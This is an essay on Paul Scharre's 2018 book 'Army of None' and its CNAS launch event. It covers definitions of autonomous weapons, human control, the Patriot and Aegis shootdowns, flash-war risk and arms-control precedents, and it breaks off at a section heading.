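# The CNAS launch of Paul Scharre's "Army of None" (2018)

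## The launch event and the case for human control

*Army of None: Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War* is a 2018 book by Paul Scharre about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, search for, select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Scharre served in Iraq and Afghanistan as a US Army Ranger. He then worked at the Pentagon as a civilian policy analyst, where he led the working group that drafted US policy on autonomy in weapons (Sauer, 2021, *Paul Scharre on weapon autonomy and the human role*). The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank where he directed the programme on technology and national security, launched the book on the evening of 24 April 2018 at the city's Madison hotel on 15th Street.

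The programme on CNAS's event page, *"Army of None" Book Launch Event* (2018), scheduled ten minutes of opening remarks by Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. Scharre would then present the book for twenty minutes and join a forty-five-minute discussion with Steve Goose and Rebecca Crootof. Goose directed the arms division of Human Rights Watch and had co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Crootof, a legal scholar, ran the Information Society Project at Yale Law School. Two weeks before the launch, states had met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons.

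CNAS offered a video of the event, but no transcript accompanies it. According to a third-party listing, the recording runs 74 minutes, close to the 75 planned for the livestream. The closest written record of Scharre's presentation is the transcript of a talk at the Carnegie Council, a New York body concerned with ethics in international affairs, which published the transcript a week later as *Army of None*.

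Work and Goose held opposing views on the subject. CNAS billed Work as an outspoken advocate of American military dominance in autonomy and artificial intelligence. *Army of None* reports that Work, while in office, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines turn out to decide faster, even if they decide badly. But he told Scharre that his limit was a weapon with human-like general intelligence. Goose's campaign, which the book says more than sixty organisations had joined, wanted a ban.

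### Three kinds of weapon

People who argue about autonomous weapons often have different machines in mind. Scharre divides an attack into searching for a target, detecting it, deciding to engage it and engaging it, and he sorts weapons by what is left for a person to do.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen, though it may guide itself to them. One example is the High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile, or HARM, which US aircraft fire at enemy radars. The pilot launches it at a particular known radar, and the missile uses an onboard sensor to follow the radar's signal. Nobody can call the missile back, but it flies for only about four and a half minutes and has a range of just over 90 kilometres, so a pilot who fired it without a known target would waste it. Homing weapons date back to at least 1943, when Germany introduced a torpedo that steered by the sound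 of ships.

The Phalanx is a gun that defends US Navy ships against incoming missiles. Most of the time a person decides whether it fires, but in wartime the crew can switch it to a mode that Scharre called "full-auto" in the Carnegie Council talk. In this mode it shoots at anything approaching with a certain altitude, speed and radar signature. It is then a supervised autonomous weapon, meaning that it selects and attacks targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. Navies and armies accept this because a salvo of missiles can arrive too fast for people to respond to each one. At least thirty countries have defences of this kind. Their operators sit close to the weapon, so in principle they can disable it by hand if it stops responding to commands.

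The Israeli Harpy is a drone that attacks radars, as HARM does, but it can circle for two and a half hours and cover some 500 kilometres. Whoever launches it needs only to believe that there are probably radars in the area. Nobody approves the particular radar it finds or can intervene before it strikes. Scharre calls such a weapon fully autonomous, to distinguish it from supervised autonomous weapons. Israel has sold the Harpy to Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey.

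HARM and the Harpy both hunt radars, and neither needs sophisticated software to recognise one. They differ in how far and how long they can search, which is why Scharre writes that "it is freedom, not intelligence, that defines an autonomous weapon." This definition is useful because it covers machines that already exist, not just future robots that think like soldiers. It also makes the boundary a matter of degree. American pilots can fire the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile, so that its radar switches on only after launch. They call this going "maddog" because the missile will then go for the first aircraft it detects. Scharre still counts it as semi-autonomous, because the pilot has a specific target in mind and the missile has little room to stray. The definition doesn't specify how much more fuel and search area would turn it into an autonomous weapon like the Harpy.

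Fully autonomous weapons are rare, even if they are technically easy to build. In the 1980s the US Navy had one, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which could fly a search pattern over the horizon and attack any Soviet ship it found. The Navy withdrew it in the early 1990s without ever having fired it in combat. People familiar with the missile told Scharre that its purpose had puzzled them, because a captain who does not know where the enemy ships are has little reason to use an expensive missile to look for them. Scharre expected more such weapons because a drone that finds no target can fly home.

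### What the law permits and what is right

Campaigners had argued that autonomous weapons would break the laws of war. Scharre replied in the Carnegie Council talk that those laws concern effects on the battlefield. Attackers may not deliberately target civilians or cause foreseeable civilian deaths out of proportion to the military purpose, but no rule requires a person to do the targeting. Legality therefore depends on the setting. A robotic vessel that hunts submarines could comply today, because a large metal object under the sea is not a school or a hospital, though it may be a friendly submarine. In a crowded city, the same freedom to search would be very hard to reconcile with the law.

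So the case for human control has to rest on more than the letter of the law, and Scharre draws on his own experience to make it. In the spring of 2004 he was with a sniper team on a mountain near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan. The team had poor cover, and villagers spotted it after sunrise. A girl of five or six came up the slope with two goats and walked a long, slow loop around the soldiers, looking at them often. She was scouting for the Taliban. Fighters came soon after she left, and during the gunfight the whole village came out, so the team had to withdraw.

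Later the soldiers discussed what they might do differently, such as searching a civilian for a radio. Shooting the girl never came up. Yet by Scharre's reading of the law they could have shot her, and a machine built to attack every lawful target would have done so, because the laws of war set no minimum age for combatants and a person who spots for the enemy is taking part in hostilities.

The story shows that a killing can be lawful and still plainly wrong, but it is weaker as a prediction about machines. The law permits attacks on combatants but does not require them, so an engineer could add a stricter rule, such as one that spares small children. Scharre himself called the case relatively simple, and whoever writes such a rule must foresee the situations in which it will matter. In the book, he writes that the soldiers thought the chirping they heard was the girl whistling to her goats,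 and realized only afterwards that it came from a radio. A machine would have had to work out what she was doing from evidence that the soldiers had partly misread.

Surrender is a better example of how a fixed rule can fail when context matters. The laws of war forbid attacking anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight) through surrender or incapacity. A member of the Carnegie Council audience asked how a drone would recognise this. Scharre answered that engineers could program the machine to hold fire when someone raises both arms and waves a white cloth, but enemy soldiers might not know this signal, and their own custom might be different. Once they learned it, they could raise their arms and keep advancing. People can often see through such a trick because they understand what the other side is trying to do. Scharre observed that computers beat people at poker by calculating odds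 and placing precise bets, without a human player's sense that someone is bluffing.

The difficulty is much greater for weapons aimed at people than for weapons aimed at objects. A radar emits a signal that reveals it. But in the Afghan mountains, Scharre saw many armed men who were not Taliban and carried guns to protect themselves from bandits, so a rifle was weak evidence that a man was Taliban. He told the audience that one could argue machines that target people should be off limits for this reason alone, but added that he was not taking that position himself.

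### Could machines kill fewer civilians?

Human judgment has a poor record too. Soldiers tire, lose their tempers and take revenge, and some commit war crimes. In the book's introduction, Scharre takes the case against human control seriously, noting that autopilots have made airliners much safer, that self-driving cars may do the same for roads, and that future weapons might distinguish a man with a rifle from one with a rake more reliably than a frightened soldier can. If so, keeping people in charge of targeting would lead to more civilian deaths.

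Scharre's first answer is that the computers of 2018 could label the objects in a picture but could not understand the situation it showed, and the decisions that worried him most depended on that understanding. His examples are the girl in Afghanistan and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 rightly judged a computer's warning of a nuclear attack to be false. His answer is an empirical claim about a technology that was changing quickly, and he limited it to the foreseeable future.

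Scharre had given a different answer in Geneva five months before the launch. In *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts*, Scharre (2017) conceded that giving up the technology could mean giving up forms of automation that would make war more humane. He then asked the delegates which decisions they would still want people to make, and why, if they had every technology they could wish for. Better software would not settle that question. But Scharre left it open, and someone who cares only about the number of civilians killed could answer "none".

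The book's third answer is that armies can often combine a machine's precision with a person's judgment, so they may not have to choose.

### Dividing the work between person and machine

Scharre distinguishes three roles that a person plays in targeting. The essential operator performs a task the weapon needs to work, such as holding a laser on the target. The fail-safe stands by to intervene if the weapon malfunctions or circumstances change. The moral agent judges whether the use of force is right.

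An incident from the air war over Kosovo shows all three. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E crews set out to destroy a mobile radar in Serbia. One crew launched a weapon that an officer in the aircraft steered remotely, using a camera in the weapon's nose, toward coordinates from the operations centre. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and the crew saw the outline of what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed an unmistakable Orthodox church and no identifiable radar.

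A satellite-guided bomb would not have needed anyone to steer it, and Scharre thinks the operator's role is generally the easiest of the three to automate. Automating the other two, fail-safe and moral agent, would require advances in artificial intelligence that he did not expect. He therefore proposes "centaur warfighting", named after chess tournaments in which a player and a computer form one team. The machine handles precision and speed, and the person remains the fail-safe and moral agent.

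His model is the C-RAM, a land-based relative of the Phalanx that protects American bases from rockets and mortars. Its radars track incoming rounds, and its software sets no-fire zones around friendly aircraft. An operator then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way before pressing a button to authorise the shot. The machine tracks aircraft better than the operator could, but the operator can react to situations the designers did not expect.

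The arrangement needs time and a communications link. The link doesn't need much bandwidth. A 12-kilobyte image from a strike in Iraq was detailed enough to tell individual vehicles apart, and a connection of 50 kilobits per second, about the speed of a 1990s modem, could carry one such image every two seconds. Time is the harder constraint. Scharre writes that in chess games with only thirty to sixty seconds for a move, the human partner adds nothing and may introduce mistakes, and he expects the same to become true at longer time limits as computers improve. For this reason he accepts supervised autonomous weapons for defence against missile salvos, but he doubts that anyone has shown a need for fully autonomous weapons that go out and attack.

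Human approval does not necessarily make an attack safe. An operator who presses the button solely because of what the screen shows is still an essential operator, since the weapon will not fire otherwise, but is no longer acting as a fail-safe or a moral agent. Scharre attributes the Patriot air-defence system's shootdowns of friendly aircraft to this kind of uncritical trust in automation. The F-15E crew could refuse the strike because they had their own picture to check against the coordinates, a few seconds to look at it, and a way to divert the weapon. Scharre calls for much the same in general terms: displays that inform a decision, training that makes operators exercise judgment, and a military culture that holds them responsible. Each of these is harder to write into a rule than a requirement that a person press a button, and harder for an outsider to check.

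Sparrow and Henschke, in *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*, doubt that the partnership will keep the human in charge. They expect many future teams to resemble the minotaur, which has a beast's head on a human body. Artificial intelligence would give the orders, and people would carry them out. Scharre's remarks about timed chess lend this prediction some support. If computers need less and less help with decisions, a commander who wants to win will feel pressure to let the computers lead.

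### "Meaningful" control and "appropriate" judgment

In the policy debate over how much a person must do, campaigners and some states call for "meaningful human control" in every use of force. American policy is worded more loosely. The Department of Defense's current directive, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

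The directive does not require anyone to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that people can exercise the required judgment through broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without manually controlling it. An officer who sends a drone like the Harpy into an area that contains only enemy radars might well meet that standard. The main safeguard is that senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. Exemptions include supervised defences like the Phalanx.

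Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012. Scharre warns readers early in the book that it does not ban autonomous weapons, and the version of 25 January 2023 did not change that. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, told reporters it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon.

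In his Geneva remarks, Scharre argued that choosing between "meaningful", "appropriate" and "necessary" mattered less than working out what the words mean. He has a point. According to The Cove, an Australian Army site, 42 states endorsed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, while British defence documents refer both to "appropriate human oversight" and to meaningful control "through context-appropriate human involvement". But the words have different implications. "Meaningful" suggests a minimum that a commander can fail to reach, whereas the "appropriate" amount of judgment may be very small in some settings. Deveraux (2026) wants the American standard to focus less on what an operator can do after activating a weapon and to be spelled out for every stage of an engagement, so that commanders at different levels know what they must decide beforehand.

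The directive is now under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) feared that a hasty rewrite could compress testing or curtail commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment, and asked how the Pentagon would limit those risks. His concern was reasonable given the Pentagon's actions earlier in the year. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it had taken coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The update was due in early September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous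 Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described it as still pending in July, and no new text appears to have come out since.

Officials describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official cites the directive as the authority for saying that a human is "always in the loop", but the directive does not require this. Practice may be stricter than the text, but DefenseScoop notes in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

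Even if a person makes the final decision to fire, software could still play a large part in choosing the target. Under Scharre's definitions, a missile is semi-autonomous if a person picks its target, even from a list drawn up by software. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from CSIS, another Washington think tank, proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

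## How autonomous weapons could cause accidents and a flash war

An autonomous weapon that complied with the laws of war could still be unsafe. A single weapon may attack something its users didn't intend, or the automated systems of two opponents may react to each other and start a fight that neither side wanted. Armed forces have already had accidents of the first kind with highly automated weapons. Scharre has no such examples of the second kind, so he argues from stock markets and Cold War nuclear crises.

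### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, one in each mode, and killed three airmen.

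On 23 March a Patriot's software mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radiation missile like HARM. A separate system for recognising friendly aircraft should have prevented the mistake, but it also failed. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, cites a British inquiry's finding that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They accepted the software's classification and fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The recognition system's weakness was already familiar from training exercises, and Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, quotes a Pentagon task force that was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

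Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before a missile was launched. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, apparently because of electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile switched on its own seeker near the end of its flight, found a US Navy F/A-18C and killed the pilot. Hawley (2017) gives this reconstruction in *Patriot Wars*. An Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, he doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

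Hawley had warned against relying on the Patriot's automatic mode in a 1992 paper. Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. But the Army was pleased with the Patriot's performance in the 1991 Gulf War, and it went on to cut training and use less experienced crews. After the shootdowns, a general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley thinks no one can realistically be expected to do this, because people are poor at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right.

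Two of the Patriot's eleven engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft, which Army investigators called unacceptable. But 60 batteries were operating while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, which gave the system millions of chances to make such a mistake. Measured against those chances, the error rate was very low. A failure too rare to show up in ordinary testing can still kill people when an army uses a weapon on this scale.

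### Aegis and the airliner

*Army of None* contrasts the Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending ships. Aegis can also fire automatically, but its crews decide in advance which threats it may engage and how, and they can turn a switch that blocks every launch. In Scharre's account, Aegis crews use automation to carry out their own intentions, whereas Patriot crews had learned to defer to it.

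However, Aegis has had the deadlier accident. On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. Ding partly blames the display, which had no indicator of whether an aircraft was rising or falling. Operators had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads or on scratch pads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer with combat experience who worked for the contractor RCA in the 1970s, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator.

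People aboard the *Vincennes*, not a machine, decided to fire on the airliner. The case still weakens Scharre's contrast, because good automation and a human decision did not prevent the shootdown. The Aegis practices he admired came after the Navy had had three decades to learn from the disaster.

### Are accidents inevitable?

Carvin (2018) explains in *War Machines* that *Army of None* weighs two theories of how organisations cope with dangerous technology. One is normal accident theory, in which the sociologist Charles Perrow holds that accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Parts of a complex system can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means each failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in.

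The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. Then a pressure valve stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this happened within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one.

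The rival theory is based on organisations that have managed hazardous technology with very few accidents. The usual examples of these "high-reliability organizations" are air traffic control, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Their staff are experienced, look for small errors before they grow, and are allowed to depart from procedure when following it would be dangerous.

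The Patriot record gives each theory some support. Perrow's fits the loss of the F/A-18 well, because few people would have predicted the combination of interference, a misunderstood order and a missile searching for a target. It fits the loss of the Tornado less well, because exercises had exposed the faulty recognition system and testing had shown that the software could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. A more careful organisation could have dealt with both problems. Hawley calls the shootdowns normal accidents and also says that Patriot units were not high-reliability organisations. These judgments are compatible, because good practice can make accidents rarer without eliminating them. The evidence favours Perrow's view that accidents cannot be eliminated. Hawley reports that after the Army changed its training, tests of Patriot upgrades still produced similar incidents when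 events did not go as planned.

Ding argues that both theories begin too late, after a weapon has entered service. Contractors traditionally write the specification first and hear from users only near the end, when changes are expensive. His explanation fits the missing altitude indicator and the neglected recognition system. But he studied three accidents and one success, software for scheduling flights out of Kabul in 2021, so his cases can show how bad development contributes to accidents but not how often.

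High-reliability methods may also transfer badly to fully autonomous weapons, because they rely on experienced people noticing that something is slightly wrong and acting on it. Nobody can do this while a fully autonomous weapon is choosing targets, so its designers and testers have to anticipate the problem. An enemy will also try to cause problems by hacking the weapon, feeding it false signals or exploiting patterns in its behavior, a threat that nuclear power plants and airliners seldom face.

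### Why supervision limits the damage

Scharre argues that a human fail-safe can stop a failure from repeating, though he does not claim that it prevents every failure. The harm a faulty weapon can do depends on how it is armed, how fast it attacks, how far it can travel and how long someone takes to correct it.

The harm from a malfunction depends partly on how quickly people can stop the weapon. Suppose a software fault makes a fleet of armed drones carry out one wrong attack a minute. The fleet will make 2 wrong attacks if supervisors stop it after 2 minutes, but 60 if nobody can reach it for 60 minutes and it has enough ammunition. Better software would not necessarily make up the difference. Even if the unsupervised fleet were ten times less likely to develop the fault, each failure would do thirty times as much harm, so the expected harm would still be three times as great.

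The drones in this example fail together because they run the same software. Soldiers make mistakes too, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same time. Single-use weapons such as the Harpy limit the damage because a faulty one can hit only one wrong target, and its owner can stop launching more.

The calculation also assumes that supervisors notice the fault quickly. Scharre credits people with preventing the Patriot shootdowns from becoming a mass killing of friendly forces, and a fully automatic Patriot might well have kept shooting. But the operators' correction was slow and partial. The second loss came ten days after the first, under rules that commanders had introduced because of the first. The Air Force, which controlled the airspace, forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission only after the second loss.

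### From flash crash to flash war

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell nearly 10 per cent within minutes. According to the regulators' report, which Scharre summarises, the crash began when a program sold a large holding within 20 minutes instead of over several hours. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell in milliseconds, reacted to the sale and to one another, driving prices down further. Other researchers dispute this account. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with using algorithms to manipulate the market, and an official at one of the regulators said his conduct was at least significantly responsible for the imbalance behind the crash. On most accounts, automated trading at least made the fall worse.

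A flash war would be the military equivalent, a rapid, unintended escalation caused by opposing automated systems reacting to each other faster than people can intervene. The conditions are similar. Rivals do not share their software, so neither can test how their systems will interact. Each has a reason to automate further if the other becomes faster, and a side that can predict its opponent's programs can try to trick them.

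Regulators responded to the crash with "circuit breakers", which halt trading when a price moves too fast. They stop a fall from feeding on itself but do not prevent sudden falls. Several trip on an average day, and more than 1,000 did on one day in August 2015. Scharre pointed out in the Carnegie Council talk that war has no regulator who could impose such a pause. Opponents can telephone each other, but in a crisis they have little reason to believe the answer. If the United States had launched a nuclear attack, it would have been unlikely to admit this to the Soviet Union.

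The analogy with trading is weaker on speed, because a sale takes effect at once but a missile or a ship has to travel. But nobody can undo a strike, whereas an exchange can cancel trades made in error.

### Crisis stability

Crisis stability means that a crisis becomes war only if leaders choose war, and not through accident, haste or misreading. In its chapter on stability, *Army of None* argues that autonomous weapons could undermine it by leaving leaders less time to decide, by continuing to operate after their owners have changed their minds, and by committing leaders to choices they made before they knew what the crisis would be like.

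Scharre's example of a hurried decision is the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov faced on 26 September 1983. The Soviet Union's early-warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. Petrov knew the system was new and thought it made no sense to start a nuclear war with five missiles. He called the operators of ground-based radars, who saw nothing. He reported a malfunction, although he later put the odds that the attack was real at about even. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre says an automated system would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do.

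When Scharre told Petrov's story on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that current language models know a great deal about context and might reason as Petrov did. Scharre agreed that they might, but doubted that they would do so reliably. Nobody has data on what a surprise nuclear attack looks like, so a system can't be properly trained or tested to recognise one. He preferred to have AI suggest reasons why a warning might be false. He also thought automation could give leaders more time by processing information faster. Petrov's case shows how much a decision can depend on knowledge from outside the machine, but it involved a warning system rather than a weapon, and it cannot show how often a human officer would make the right decision.

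The recall problem arises when a weapon has no communications link, either by design or because an enemy has jammed it. Its software then determines whether it goes home, keeps watching, attacks targets chosen beforehand or looks for new ones. At the Carnegie Council, Scharre gave the example of the *Sea Hunter*, a $20 million robotic ship that the US Navy built to follow submarines. He asked whether it should defend itself if sailors from another country boarded it while its link was down. China had earlier seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, then returned it after a protest and blamed a junior person. If the drone had been armed and programmed to resist, it might have killed people, and the two governments would have had to explain the deaths.

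Instructions to a human commander can be vaguer than instructions to a machine. A captain can follow an order to use force in self-defence but not start a war, even though nobody has spelled out every case. Scharre warns that sending an armed, fully autonomous drone on patrol during a crisis could mean delegating to it the decision to begin hostilities. The drone might attack a lawful target when its owners wanted no attack.

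The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 shows why leaders may not want to be bound by an earlier plan. President Kennedy's advisers had agreed that if Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, the United States would attack the missile site responsible. On 27 October a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 and killed its pilot. An automated system following the advisers' plan would have struck, but Kennedy held back. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the nuclear missiles from Cuba. The incident also offers an argument for automation, because the Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without Moscow's approval, and a machine programmed to wait for that approval would not have fired.

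The book acknowledges that autonomy could make a crisis safer in other ways. Remotely controlled forces are useless without communications, so an enemy has a strong reason to strike satellites and other links first. If the forces could keep fighting without those links, the enemy would gain less from such a strike and might be less tempted to launch it. Unpredictable weapons might also encourage caution, since nobody would want to send ships near machines that might open fire for unknown reasons.

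The first of these effects is easier to rely on than the second because it requires only that an enemy believe the weapons would keep working. For the second, leaders must recognise the danger in time and be able to keep their distance. The second effect also depends on the same unpredictability that could start a fight by accident.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) draw on the Cold War and experience with remotely controlled drones. They expect autonomous weapons to be harmful overall, spreading and setting off an arms race that makes crises less stable. Scharre's account gives design a larger role, with much depending on whether a weapon can be recalled, where its owners send it, and whether its orders allow it to fire first.

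### How plausible is a flash war?

In answer to a question at the Carnegie Council talk, Scharre himself called a flash war between physical weapons "probably not that plausible". Robots might start shooting at each other, he said, but they would have to move through the real world, probably slowly enough for people to begin to react. He was more worried about cyberspace, where programs can interact in milliseconds and the pressure to automate is greater.

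In the later 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre estimated that missiles might arrive within 20 minutes, but a full exchange could last several hours and a ground invasion would take days at least. Russian cyberattacks, by contrast, have disabled Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds. He thought large-scale fighting too fast for people to manage might be 30 or 40 years away, except in cyberspace.

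These estimates suggest that a sudden war between robots is unlikely, but they do less to address the worry about recalling weapons. A clash that lasts three hours gives leaders time to intervene only if they know what is happening and can still communicate with their weapons. In cyberspace, programs could certainly attack each other too fast for anyone to follow, but it is less clear how this would lead to war, because leaders would usually still have to decide whether to respond with force. They would be under great pressure to do so if the attacks cut off supplies of fuel or food, which Scharre noted now depend on the internet.

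*AI and Autonomy in War*, from the American research organisation CNA, found that common fears about autonomous weapons either did not match current technology or overlooked that armed forces use weapons as one part of a larger process. It rated the real risk from these weapons as low. That reasonably corrects stories about robots out of control, but CNA defined risk by outcomes such as civilian casualties and friendly fire. A weapon that rarely caused such harm could still sink the wrong ship during a crisis.

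There is also an older debate about whether wars begin by accident at all. In a 1995 article that Ding refers to, the political scientist Dan Reiter argued that states almost never go to war to forestall an attack they think is coming. If he is right, leaders have generally been able to hold back after a shock, as Kennedy did over the U-2. But Reiter studied wars in which people decided whether to fire, so his evidence cannot settle what would happen if automated systems were already shooting.

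## What arms control could achieve

Rival powers share an interest in avoiding a war that their machines start by accident. In the last chapters of *Army of None*, Scharre asks whether they could reduce that risk by agreeing to limit autonomous weapons. He lists more than forty past attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, and tries to work out why some succeeded.

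### Why some bans last

*Army of None* argues that a ban's success depends mainly on how horrible the weapon seems, how useful it is to armies and how many countries must cooperate. Usefulness counts most. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than poison gas, but they can decide a war, and the states that have them have not given them up. Popes banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1097 and 1139. But a crossbow let a barely trained commoner kill a knight, and European armies were using it widely by the end of the twelfth century. The number of countries matters because one state that breaks an agreement can cause the rest to abandon it. The two Cold War superpowers could settle limits between themselves, whereas in the early twentieth century all the great powers had to agree.

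Legal status has surprisingly little effect on whether arms control works. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, yet the United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons without any formal agreement. Scharre thinks states show restraint mainly because they fear retaliation in kind. During the Second World War, Japan used gas against China, which had none, and Germany murdered people in gas chambers, but neither used it against an enemy that could retaliate with gas. A treaty helps mainly by setting a limit that both sides recognise.

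Each side must also be able to see whether the other is complying. Inspections are one way to do this, but the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas had none, and the battleships limited by the interwar naval treaties were hard to hide. Going without inspections is more dangerous when a weapon is easy to hide. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons.

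In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) add that armed forces must be able to obey the rule, a condition the book does not emphasize. Maritime law required a warship to warn a merchant vessel and see its crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main protection, and it had no room for the merchant crew. German submarines initially followed the rules in the First World War, then abandoned them. In the Second World War, as Scharre recalled in a 2024 Carnegie Council podcast, the United States declared unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. A rule that a person must approve every attack would put similar pressure on an army whose drones had lost their radio links to jamming.

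These findings are one researcher's reading of very different cases, and the factors overlap. A weapon is also easy to call marginal after states have given it up. The comparison between gas and bombing is more informative because the same governments faced both choices in the same war.

### Poison gas and the bombing of cities

Germany made the first successful large-scale gas attack at Ypres in April 1915, releasing 170 tons of chlorine from canisters. When France and Britain protested, Germany replied that the 1899 ban covered only gas delivered by projectiles. Soon both sides were firing gas shells, some 66 million by the end of the war. Yet gas caused less than 1 per cent of the war's deaths, because troops with protective gear usually survived it. By 1939 governments knew that gas would not win a war and that the enemy would retaliate with gas. All the major powers kept stocks but hardly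 used them on the battlefield.

Governments also tried to spare cities. In September 1939 President Roosevelt asked them not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, on the grounds that the law protected only undefended cities. Poland could do little in return. But Hitler ordered his air force to attack military targets in Britain, which could retaliate, and kept the decision to launch terror raids for himself.

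This restraint broke down in steps. After German bombers killed about a thousand civilians in Rotterdam, Britain began attacking railways and factories in Germany, with bombers so inaccurate that they hit the surrounding towns. On 24 August 1940 several German crews got lost at night and bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin, and Germany responded with the Blitz.

Scharre explains the difference with an idea from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining between enemies. Limits hold best when they are simple and absolute, such as "no gas." A rule against bombing cities leaves open how close a factory may be to houses and how many stray bombs count as a mistake. Leaders could also keep gas under central control, whereas any lost bomber crew could break the rule on cities.

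Clarity was probably not the only cause. Gas had already disappointed the generals, but Britain's air force had built its strategy around bombing. Hugh Trenchard, its chief after the First World War, claimed, apparently without evidence, that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times its physical damage. Bombing did not break morale in either country, but air forces that expected it to would have had reason to break even a very clear rule.

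### Blinding lasers and land mines

The ban on blinding lasers is the usual example of a ban that came before a weapon was in common use. States adopted it in 1995 as a protocol to the CCW, the UN convention under which they now discuss autonomous weapons. The protocol covers lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, whatever their power, so engineers could not make the rule obsolete by changing a specification. Armies also gave up little, because they may still use "dazzlers" that blind an enemy temporarily.

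Crootof, the legal scholar on the launch panel, argued in a 2015 Lawfare article that the laser ban is a poor precedent for autonomous weapons. She identified eight factors that affect a ban's chances, which Scharre and Lamberth summarise. A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes needless injury or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, if it has little proven military use, and if armies have other ways to do the same job. A narrow, clear prohibition helps, and earlier treaties and public pressure can too. The other two factors are how many states join and which ones.

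Autonomous weapons do badly on most of this list. A missile from an autonomous drone wounds people the same way as any other missile. The drone can be restricted to attacking warships on the open sea, so it is not inherently indiscriminate. When an enemy jams all communications, it may be the only weapon that can hunt a moving target.

Land mines are a more encouraging precedent for campaigners. A 1980 CCW protocol regulated their use but failed to protect civilians. In 1997 a group of states banned antipersonnel mines completely in a treaty outside the CCW, and a similar treaty on cluster munitions followed in 2008. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use the weapons. The exceptions are in the definitions, which exclude anti-vehicle mines and some shells that most people would call cluster munitions. Scharre thinks this drafting was effective because a weapon is easier to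 stigmatise when it appears to be wrong in every case.

### The dispute over a complete ban

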